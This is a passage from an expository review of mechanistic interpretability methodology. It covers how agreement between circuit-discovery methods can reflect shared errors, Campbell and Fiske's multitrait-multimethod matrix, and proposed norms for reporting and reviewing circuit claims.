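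The joint post also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally traced more of the influence on the answer back to the prompt than single-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically more. Adding a direct linear connection to single-layer transcoders reduced their prediction error but generally didn't improve tracing. Further training brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's, but it didn't improve tracing either. Researchers choosing a transcoder therefore can't use one of these measures in place of another.

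Later work has extended the method to other kinds of model and to some of the parts it had left out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4B, which processes both images and text, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests an image generator with all 32 of its MLP layers replaced and no error terms, which is stricter than a test that uses error terms to correct for differences from the original model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts attribution graphs, has added graphs that also trace attention.

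Researchers have also begun to specify what a graph must show to support a claim. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans a rhyme. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must causally affect the word it writes. A graph in which features for "rabbit" are active at the line break meets only the first condition.

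## When methods agree because they share an error

Researchers often support a circuit claim by showing that a second method finds the same circuit. The value of this agreement depends on how often the second method would repeat the first one's mistakes, which researchers can't learn from either result.

### What a second positive result adds

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, of which 100 belong to the circuit. Each method flags 90% of the components that belong and 10% of those that don't. These figures are invented.

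| Components flagged by | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two methods with independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two methods, the second repeating 80% of the first one's false positives | 81 | 72 | 53% |
| Those two similar methods, and a third that repeats 80% of their shared false positives | 73 | 58 | 56% |
| Those two similar methods, and a third with independent errors | 73 | 7 | 91% |

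Suppose a component has a 10% chance of belonging to the circuit before any test, and one positive result raises this to 50%. A second positive result raises it to 90% if the two methods' errors are independent, but only to 53% if the second method usually repeats the first one's false positives. From 53%, a third positive result raises the probability to 56% if the third method has the same weakness, or to 91% if its errors are independent.

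The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{q} = \frac{0.9}{q}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the second method flags a false component that the first has already flagged. If $q$ is 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. If $q$ is 0.9, they are even, as they were after one method, because the second method is as likely to confirm a mistake as a true component.

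Two good methods often agree even when their errors are independent, because both detect the real components. Their errors are related if, among components that don't belong in the circuit, the second method is more likely to flag those that the first flagged. The overlap between the two methods' circuits doesn't show whether this is happening, because real components and shared mistakes both increase it.

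### When lines of evidence are independent

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting or deriving it. If a conclusion has $m$ independent supports and each fails with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability $p_0^m$. Three supports that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. This advantage disappears if the supports fail together, and Wimsatt warned that wrongly assuming independence creates an illusion of robustness.

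His main example concerns group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms rather than between individuals. Biologists had built many mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it in flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection working in the opposite direction.

Wade re-examined twelve of the models. They differed in most of their assumptions, but each made at least three of the same five, and five of the models made all five. All five assumptions were unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect. Both supporters and sceptics of group selection built these models, so a wish to disprove it doesn't explain the error.

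A long list of differences between two methods is poor evidence that they are independent. The models in this case differed in many ways but shared the assumptions that led to their common conclusion. Wade's experiment could reveal the error because its results came from real beetles and didn't depend on those assumptions.

Philosophers still disagree about which kind of independence matters. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticises an argument that agreement between models supports their common result. The argument requires the models to be probabilistically independent, which Harris considers unfeasible. This criticism concerns idealised models, and measurements on a real network may come closer to being independent.

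Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence doesn't capture the relevant kind of diversity. He sketches an alternative in which new evidence adds diversity by ruling out a rival explanation of the earlier result. This is easier to apply to a circuit than a formula is. Suppose patching flags a head, and the rival explanations are that the corrupted prompts are unusual or that the patch put the model in an unfamiliar state. A second method that uses the same prompts and the same kind of patch rules out neither explanation. Using different corrupted prompts could rule out the first explanation but not the second.

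Methods can also agree because none of them can detect the relevant difference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up are quite different tests, but all suggest that the filings are the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the paper argues that ablating part of a circuit shows the effect of that kind of ablation on the prompts tested, and that other explanations may predict the same effect.

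### A neuron that changed meaning with the dataset

The clearest demonstration of an error from shared data concerns the meaning of neurons rather than circuits. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied the 768 values in BERT's final summary of a sentence, which it calls neurons. It used the common method of finding the ten sentences that activate a neuron most and looking for what those sentences have in common.

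When a model was given questions from the website Quora, its neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. When the same model was given passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron was most active on historical events with dates. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described characters taking out or picking up objects.

To find out how common this was, the researchers asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction in BERT's activations, or a random draw of sentences.

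| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | The annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators usually agreed that a neuron's top sentences had a pattern, but across the four datasets each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Using two annotators can guard against one person imagining a pattern, but because both read the same sentences, they can't tell whether the pattern comes from the neuron or the dataset. A language model asked to describe the neuron from those sentences would have the same problem.

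The random directions, which served as a null model, produced patterns as often as the neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within a dataset, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but the subject they share differs between datasets.

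Some directions did have a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether each of 915 words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of the neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would give, so some of these relationships are probably real, but a researcher with only one dataset couldn't have told which ones.

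### What circuit methods have in common

Circuit methods can share more than their prompts. The table lists six things they may have in common and the evidence that each can make methods agree even when the claimed mechanism is absent.

| Shared part | How it could produce agreement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every method misses what the prompts don't vary, or mistakes a quirk of the text for the mechanism | Demonstrated for the meaning of neurons; the blind spot in patching follows from its definition |
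| Replacement signal | Every method puts the model in the same unusual state, or replaces information with an identical copy | Blind spot demonstrated in a compiled network |
| Output metric | Every score rewards the same distortion of the output | Demonstrated for scores, relative to a behavioural yardstick |
| Answer key | The key and the method being tested come from similar procedures | Argued |
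| Learned dictionary | The same features define the explanation and the test | Shared errors demonstrated on artificial data; argued for attribution graphs |
| Architecture | The network's wiring produces the effect whatever the network has learned | Demonstrated for dictionaries, alignment searches and ablations |

The best example of a shared error among circuits is the compiled network that calculates the proportion of "x". The three discovery methods that Miller and colleagues re-scored all recovered the same circuit, which lacked the edge that carries token positions. Resampling can't detect that edge because token positions don't vary between inputs. The circuit correctly describes what does vary, but it leaves out part of what the program uses.

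Methods that use the same replacement signals can also select the same wrong components if the ablation distorts the context in the same way each time. The evidence for this is less direct. Geng and colleagues showed that the distortion can change which of two circuits scores higher, but they didn't test whether it makes two discovery methods select the same false component.

Their results do show that different metrics can share an error. On the indirect object task with zero ablation, the logit difference and the probability difference each ranked the worse circuit higher in about three quarters of pairs. If the two figures cover the same pairs, both metrics were wrong on at least about half of them. However, these errors are about behaviour, and not necessarily about the mechanism.

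Published answer keys are harder to assess because nobody has an independent key to compare them with. Besides testing whether published components are recovered, Khadka checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't work. These two checks also depend on replacing activations, so a fault in that method could affect all three. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any published circuit is wrong.

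Learned dictionaries can share errors even when researchers train them separately. Three of the dictionary types that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data found nearly the same small share of the true features, mostly common ones, so comparing them would probably have looked reassuring. The concern with attribution graphs is that researchers use the same dictionary to draw the graph and to choose the interventions that test it.

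The architecture is the hardest shared part to remove, because every method has to run on the same network. For example, the LayerNorm rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found in their work on self-repair affected zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, so all three could exaggerate how much later components were compensating.

None of these studies shows several methods agreeing on a whole circuit in an ordinary trained language model and all being wrong about it. The compiled network is the closest case, and it involves one missing edge. Such a failure would be hard to demonstrate in an ordinary model because no one knows its true circuit, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that shared errors are rare.

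### Comparing tasks as well as methods

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) pointed out that a score reflects both the trait a test is supposed to measure and the method it uses. Two tests of one trait may therefore agree because their methods are similar. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare every pair of results.

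One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of different traits, such as courtesy and honesty, correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. But their ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings agreed with one another mainly because they shared a method, and they may have reflected a general impression of each child.

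Campbell and Fiske set out four conditions:

1. Different methods should agree substantially about the same trait.
2. That agreement should be higher than the agreement between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the agreement between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same way whichever method the researcher uses.

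The first condition concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity, which is whether a test distinguishes its trait from others. For circuits, tasks take the place of traits, and Jaccard overlap can replace correlation. The table gives invented overlaps for two possible outcomes of running both EAP and ACDC on two tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than.

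| Circuits compared | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: EAP and ACDC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than: EAP and ACDC | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP: indirect object and greater-than | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| ACDC: indirect object and greater-than | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Indirect object by EAP, greater-than by ACDC | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Greater-than by EAP, indirect object by ACDC | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first two rows are the same in both outcomes, so a researcher who compared methods only within each task would find both equally convincing. In outcome A, the methods agree about each task and find different circuits for different tasks. In outcome B, the circuits one method finds for different tasks overlap more than the circuits different methods find for the same task, so the third condition fails. Circuits that share neither a task nor a method still overlap by about 0.5, so most of the 0.60 isn't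 specific to the task.

The fourth condition needs at least three tasks, since two tasks have only one relationship to compare. Circuit size also matters because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain half of a model's components would have an expected overlap of about a third.

Outcome B doesn't prove that the methods share an error, because the two tasks may use the same components. Two heads in the indirect object circuit also behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens, so tasks do share some components. Campbell and Fiske recognised the same ambiguity in an animal study, where high correlations throughout the matrix could have come from related drives or from related methods. They thought researchers might often have to settle for relative validity, which is evidence of something specific to a trait beyond what the methods share.

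Adding tasks with less in common helps somewhat, because a shared error becomes more plausible if the overlap remains high when the tasks seem to need different computations. But the tasks may still depend on a common bottleneck. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that a bottleneck can be necessary for every computation that passes through it without carrying out any of them in particular.

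It can also be hard to decide what counts as the method. Campbell and Fiske said that this depends on the researcher's intent, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an update of their framework, still lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method as one of the problems in using it. In circuit research, corrupted prompts are hard to classify. They belong to the method because the researcher chooses them, but they also help define the behaviour under study.

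### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, an unreviewed online project whose introduction names no authors, applies the matrix to circuits. It requires circuits found by different methods for the same task to overlap more than circuits found by the same method for different tasks. It also requires circuits found by the same method for different tasks to overlap more than circuits that share neither task nor method. The second requirement is strange because two methods with no bias of their own could fail it, and Campbell and Fiske didn't impose it.

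The project also distinguishes three ways methods can agree without supporting a circuit. They may share a bias, one may use the other's output, or they may agree only at a particular threshold. The second happens, for example, when a researcher limits the search to components that activation patching found, then uses path patching to confirm the circuit.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* proposes using at least two methods from different "evidence families", such as causal and structural, and suggests a minimum overlap of 0.5 for circuits with up to 20 components. But these families are a poor guide to whether two methods are independent. The project classes activation patching as causal and distributed alignment search as representational, so the pair meets the requirement for different families. Yet distributed alignment search learns its directions through interchange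 interventions, which are a form of patching. The two methods could use the same prompts, replace activations in the same layer and measure the same output.

Campbell and Fiske's view that independence is a matter of degree seems more useful here. At one extreme, a researcher repeats a method with a different random seed, which tests reliability. EAP and EAP-IG are slightly further apart, but both use gradients and usually the same pairs of prompts. A method that uses only the weights is much further from either.

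### Checks that can separate a mechanism from a shared error

The most direct check is to change only the part that the methods share. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this when they kept the neuron and changed the dataset. With circuits, it is best to make the change in both methods. As an invented example, suppose the EAP and ACDC circuits overlap by 0.70 with one kind of corrupted prompt. The researcher switches both methods to another kind, and the two new circuits also overlap by 0.70, but they overlap with the old ones by only 0.20. The methods still agree, but the circuits they find depend largely on the prompts.

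That result could arise without an error, because one kind of corrupted prompt might reveal the components that detect a repeated name and the other those that detect its position. The researcher would then have found two parts of the mechanism. If the researcher changed the prompts for only one method, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the overlap could fall if that method simply works badly with the new prompts.

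Researchers can estimate how much two methods would agree without the claimed mechanism by running both on a null model, which lacks it, and measuring the overlap between their results. Methods that must return 100 edges will do so even when the mechanism is absent. If the overlap is 0.6 in both the null model and the real one, it isn't evidence for the mechanism. As with faithfulness scores, the best null model is a trained network that solves the task in a different way, though researchers seldom have one.

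Researchers who plant a circuit in a model can measure $q$ from the probability example. With invented figures again, if the first method flags 40 components outside the planted circuit and the second flags 30 of the same 40, $q$ is 0.75. The estimate may not apply to an ordinary model. InterpBench's training favours methods that swap activations, so these methods may share fewer errors on its models than on a language model.

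Analysing the weights avoids several of the shared parts at once. Mechanistic Validity describes one version, which calculates a table for an attention head:

$$T = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into embeddings, $W_{OV}$ turns the vector at the attended position into the head's output, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Each entry shows how much attending to one token would raise the logit of another. A name mover should have large entries where the two tokens are the same name. The calculation needs no prompts, replacement activations or learned dictionary, so a fault in any of these can't make it agree with patching.

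It has different weaknesses, because the formula leaves out LayerNorm and anything earlier layers do to the embedding, and it can't show whether the head attends to a name during the task. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* argues more generally that evidence from weights misses dynamic behaviour, while evidence from activations can miss structure, so the two together are stronger than either alone.

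The project's example of close agreement between the two kinds of evidence, an overlap of 0.67 on the indirect object circuit, is hypothetical. In the comparison it reports running, on subject-verb agreement, a circuit from weight analysis and one from EAP had almost no overlap. The project suggests that one method may be faulty, that the two may detect different real properties, or that "the subject-verb agreement circuit" may not be a precise enough target. A planted circuit would help test the first explanation, since it would show whether either method can find the right components when the answer is known.

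## Proposed rules for reporting and reviewing circuit claims

The checks described so far help readers only if researchers run them and report the results, including the unfavourable ones. The field developed with few rules, but since 2025 several groups have proposed ways to make running and reporting these checks routine.

### Review in forums and comment threads

Many of the works that set the field's early standards appeared online rather than in journals. *Curve Detectors* came out in the web publication *Distill*, Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in its own online series, and Redwood Research posted its work on causal scrubbing on the AI Alignment Forum. Lan and colleagues, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2024), credit many of the field's advances to its open online communities, where newcomers can question experts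 directly.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how early researchers in language processing and computer vision asked similar questions but often worked separately. The groups later came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability", but Joshi and colleagues point out that words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" still mean different things in different papers.

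This history makes criticism fast and public, but hard to find later. For example, a forum reader corrected Miller and colleagues' account of mean ablation in a comment on their post. In another case, from Lan and colleagues, a commenter tested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the conference paper will see the 87% and won't learn that there was a question about it. When Heap and colleagues published their results on random transformers, Samuel Marks replied on X that researchers had already done the experiment at least three times.

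Formal peer review hasn't solved the problem. Lan and colleagues note that both rival explanations of the group multiplication networks had passed it.

### What the open-problems review asked for

In January 2025, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations published a joint review of the field's unsolved problems. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that researchers had commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They asked that an explanation make good predictions about the network, and described several ways to test this:

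1. Predict when a component will be active, or what will happen when a researcher ablates it.
2. Predict unusual failures, or use the explanation to construct an input that causes one.
3. Build a replacement part by hand. Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detectors.
4. Recover the right answer in a network whose mechanism is already known.
5. Use the explanation to achieve a practical goal.
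6. Achieve that goal as well as the best methods that don't use interpretability, on tasks that nobody picked to suit the explanation.

The last test is the most demanding, and the review says researchers seldom attempt it.

Sharkey and colleagues also observe that many researchers check an explanation by applying a second method, and say that a different result invalidates the hypothesis. This is too simple, because the matrix and coset accounts of the group multiplication networks differed, yet each described the neurons correctly.

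Another request was for "model organisms", a few networks that everyone studies in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies. A good candidate would take little compute to run and have public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 has only some of these properties. Shared models would make it easier to check one study against another, but according to the review, methods developed on small models may not work where safety matters.

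In their review, Sharkey and colleagues also raise concerns about false confidence in industry and politics. Companies do much of the field's research, publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim the review calls false.

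### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers who make causal claims about circuits should state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. Economists are already expected to do this. If they claim that a job-training programme raised wages, for instance, they might state the assumption that people who joined didn't differ from the others in any unmeasured way. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers often report a score instead of stating such assumptions.

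| Method | Score usually reported | What the score leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | Whether the circuit includes every route, and whether the patch opened a dormant one |
| Altering a sparse autoencoder's features | Change in behaviour | Whether the features are the model's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange accuracy | Whether the search found a real match or created one |
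| Probing followed by ablation | Effect of the ablation | Whether the concept sits in one place, and whether the ablation removed all of it |

Their proposed norm has five parts:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
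4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what remains of the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this rule to the indirect object circuit. A paper reporting the circuit would state that the circuit contains every route, that patching opens no parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. It would then test the first two statements.

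Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first assumption. Their completeness search found large mismatches, which they reported. For this paper, the norm would mostly have changed the emphasis by putting the failed test next to the 87%, so that readers didn't have to look for it.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that papers rarely disclose their assumptions. They chose the papers to cover several methods, not at random. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept the two separate. Both of the papers that kept them separate were critiques of existing methods, and one was the paper by Makelov and colleagues on misleading directions.

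One person coded these ten papers, and some of the labels are open to dispute. The audit lists no test that could have refuted the indirect object circuit, despite the completeness search. It also lists Wang and colleagues as having patched 10 heads, although their circuit alone has 26.

In a second audit, two people independently coded each of 30 papers, reading only the title, abstract and basic publication details. Lin and Liu again report that none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and they call this their robust finding. But the coders couldn't have seen such a section in the body of a paper, so the second audit adds almost nothing to the first on this point.

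The audit is more informative about how abstracts use scores. Of the 30 abstracts, 19 substituted a score for an assumption if the coders' disagreements are resolved in the authors' favour, and 26 if they are resolved against them. By the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think published critiques of patching have made its users more careful, though the groups are too small to show this.

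Agreement between the coders was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 for substituted scores and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder relabelled the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier disclosure labels was close to chance, at 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough to recognise. An unclear coding scheme or the decision to read only abstracts could also explain it. Readers need to know a paper's assumptions whether or not most papers omit them, so the case for the norm doesn't depend on the exact counts.

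### Matching the words to the evidence

Authors can also overstate a result by choosing the wrong verb. Joshi and colleagues sort both evidence and claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal from this layer |
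| 2. Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this one case |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. A probe that predicts refusal gives only level 1 evidence, because the model may never use the information the probe reads. Patching gives level 2 evidence. If a paper then refers to "the circuit", a reader may infer that no other circuit could produce the behavior, which patching hasn't shown.

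Joshi and colleagues measured the gap in 186 claims from 50 papers. Each claim received one level for its method and another for its wording, and the gap was

$$\max(0, \text{claim level} - \text{method level})$$

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported, 41.1% by one level and 12.4% by two. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overclaiming, at 64%. Overclaiming was no worse in abstracts than elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

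The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with some human oversight. Checking 43 claims against the papers led to corrections to the coding of 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of the claim. Seven language models then coded all the claims again with the same instructions, and rated between 34% and 66% of them as too strong. Claude Opus 4.5's figure changed to 42% in this second round because the procedure was more standardised.

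Joshi and colleagues had set a target of 0.6 for agreement between the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models reached 0.66 on the level of the method but only 0.56 on the level of the wording. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even good agreement would show consistency, not accuracy, since the models learned from much of the same text and could share errors. They also warn against using the result as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong, since a paper that says "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found".

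Under the proposed checklist, authors state seven things: the quantity measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, whether the method's level is high enough for the claim, which alternatives remain, which settings they varied, and where the result applies. For example, an author who found a circuit by patching GPT-2 small would either run further tests or write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit", and would limit the claim to that model and task.

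But the checklist doesn't match the study's coding scheme. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, while the scheme puts "encodes" at level 3. It also puts interchange interventions at level 3, while the scheme puts them at level 2. An author could complete the checklist correctly and still publish a sentence that counts as too strong under the scheme. If the people who designed the levels classify a common verb in two ways, reviewers will probably disagree about it too. Asking authors to name the remaining alternatives and the limits of the result avoids this problem.

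### Continuous review and tracking dependencies

A paper that meets all these requirements can still become misleading when someone later finds a fault in a method it used. In a proposal published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues suggest continuing review after publication on a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms of single figures. Over time, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence.

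In the most original part of the proposal, each claim would link to the experiments, assumptions and other claims that support it. If one of these turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

A record of what each result depends on would address shared errors more directly than a rule that only requires two methods. For example, Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods on a compiled network that calculates the proportion of "x", and scored them against an answer key made with zero ablation. Miller and colleagues later showed that this key was wrong for methods that use resampling. With a record of dependencies, anyone relying on the original scores would have been warned. The same record could reveal that two apparently separate results rest on one set of prompts or one learned dictionary.

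Drawing up such a record would take a lot of work, and researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on. Lan and colleagues would let them keep competing versions. They also suggest that AI agents could trace the links, rerun the code from papers and estimate how certain each claim is, with people checking the results. Rerunning code can expose a figure that the code doesn't reproduce, but not a badly chosen ablation, because the rerun uses the same ablation.

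Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors fix the model version and test data, inspect the corrupted prompts, and reproduce the main plots with new prompts and random seeds. These checks reveal no problems, but the auditors then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference instead, several components that had seemed important have little or no effect, and the auditors reject the central claim.

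The example shows that a study can be reproducible and still not support its conclusion. But the auditors go too far when they treat the logit difference as the true effect, because Geng and colleagues found that either metric can favour the worse circuit. A disagreement between two metrics is a reason to withhold the claim, but it doesn't show which metric is right.

The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues published. They recognise that checking other people's work brings little prestige, but hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers. It is unknown whether employers would value these portfolios.

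### Objections to standard rules

A completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Lan and colleagues would treat their guidelines as one consideration among many, not as proof that a study is sound. The rules themselves can also be flawed. For example, the Mechanistic Validity project requires two "families" of evidence, but two closely related methods can meet that requirement.

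Others think it is too early to set standards, or that methods change too quickly for standards to last. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as patching have lasted, and that waiting will leave a larger and more disorganised literature to sort out. The objection still has some merit. In 2022, a rule that preferred the indirect object circuit with the best faithfulness score would have selected the naive circuit of 13 heads. Newer thresholds, such as an overlap of 0.8 between repeated runs or 80% agreement before a company files an explanation under EU law, could become outdated too. Requiring authors to report their choices and results is safer, because readers can reinterpret them when the standards change.

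Nanda and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in December 2025. Under the name "pragmatic interpretability", they argued that researchers should judge an explanation by what it helps them do. Joshi and colleagues summarise the approach as choosing measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal, such as making a model safer, and counting success on those tasks as progress. Scores for how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, or how readable its features are, wouldn't count. Random transformers also earned good scores of this kind, and this approach would avoid much of that problem.

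Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a substitute task is informative only if it carries over to the real task. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They think researchers could predict such failures if they knew which assumptions a result depends on. They concede that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An engineer can test how well a monitor detects harmful requests in new data, and compare it with a monitor that ignores the model's internals, without knowing exactly how either works. Sharkey and colleagues want more comparisons of this kind. But practical success is poor evidence for a mechanism, as the dispute over fact editing showed. Researchers can rely on practical tests if they claim only that a tool works, but they need the other checks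 as well if they claim to know why.

### What each rule would catch

These rules are still mostly proposals. Lin and Liu recommend theirs for the submission checklists of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine learning conferences. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach, and Barez and colleagues describe its standards as still evolving. Existing efforts are voluntary. MIB offers public leaderboards, the group Second Look Research replicates published studies, and David Bau's laboratory runs ARBOR, an open project where researchers share partial results.

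The table compares seven rules that researchers could adopt without waiting for a conference to require them. The estimates of the effort each rule takes are rough and assume that the researchers already have working code.

| Rule | Error it catches | Error it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out prompts | A circuit or direction that fits only the prompts used to find it | A fault common to old and new prompts; the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small passed with new names and templates | Low: more prompts and some extra runs |
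| Use several ablations | A score that depends on one kind of replacement | An effect common to all of them, such as the rescaling by LayerNorm | Low to moderate: one more evaluation for each ablation, and a judgement about which suits the claim |
| Compare with null models | A result that the method would also report without the claimed mechanism | A wrong account of something the network really learned | Low for reshuffled labels; high if each null model needs a new dictionary, at about 12 GPU-hours each in one study |
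| Report stability figures | A circuit that changes with the sample of prompts or the settings | A mistake that the method repeats every time | Moderate to high: 100 or more repeats of the discovery method |
| Test the method on planted circuits | A method that misses known components or adds false ones | Failures that occur only in ordinary models, with their backups and overlapping features | High for whoever trains the networks, low for those who reuse them |
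| State the assumptions | A claim that goes further than its evidence, or a condition that nobody tested | A false assumption that neither authors nor reviewers recognise | Low for writing them down; higher for testing them |
| Seek independent replication | Coding mistakes, unreported choices and results that only one team can obtain | A flaw in the method, if the second team uses the same one | High: another team's time, with little career reward |
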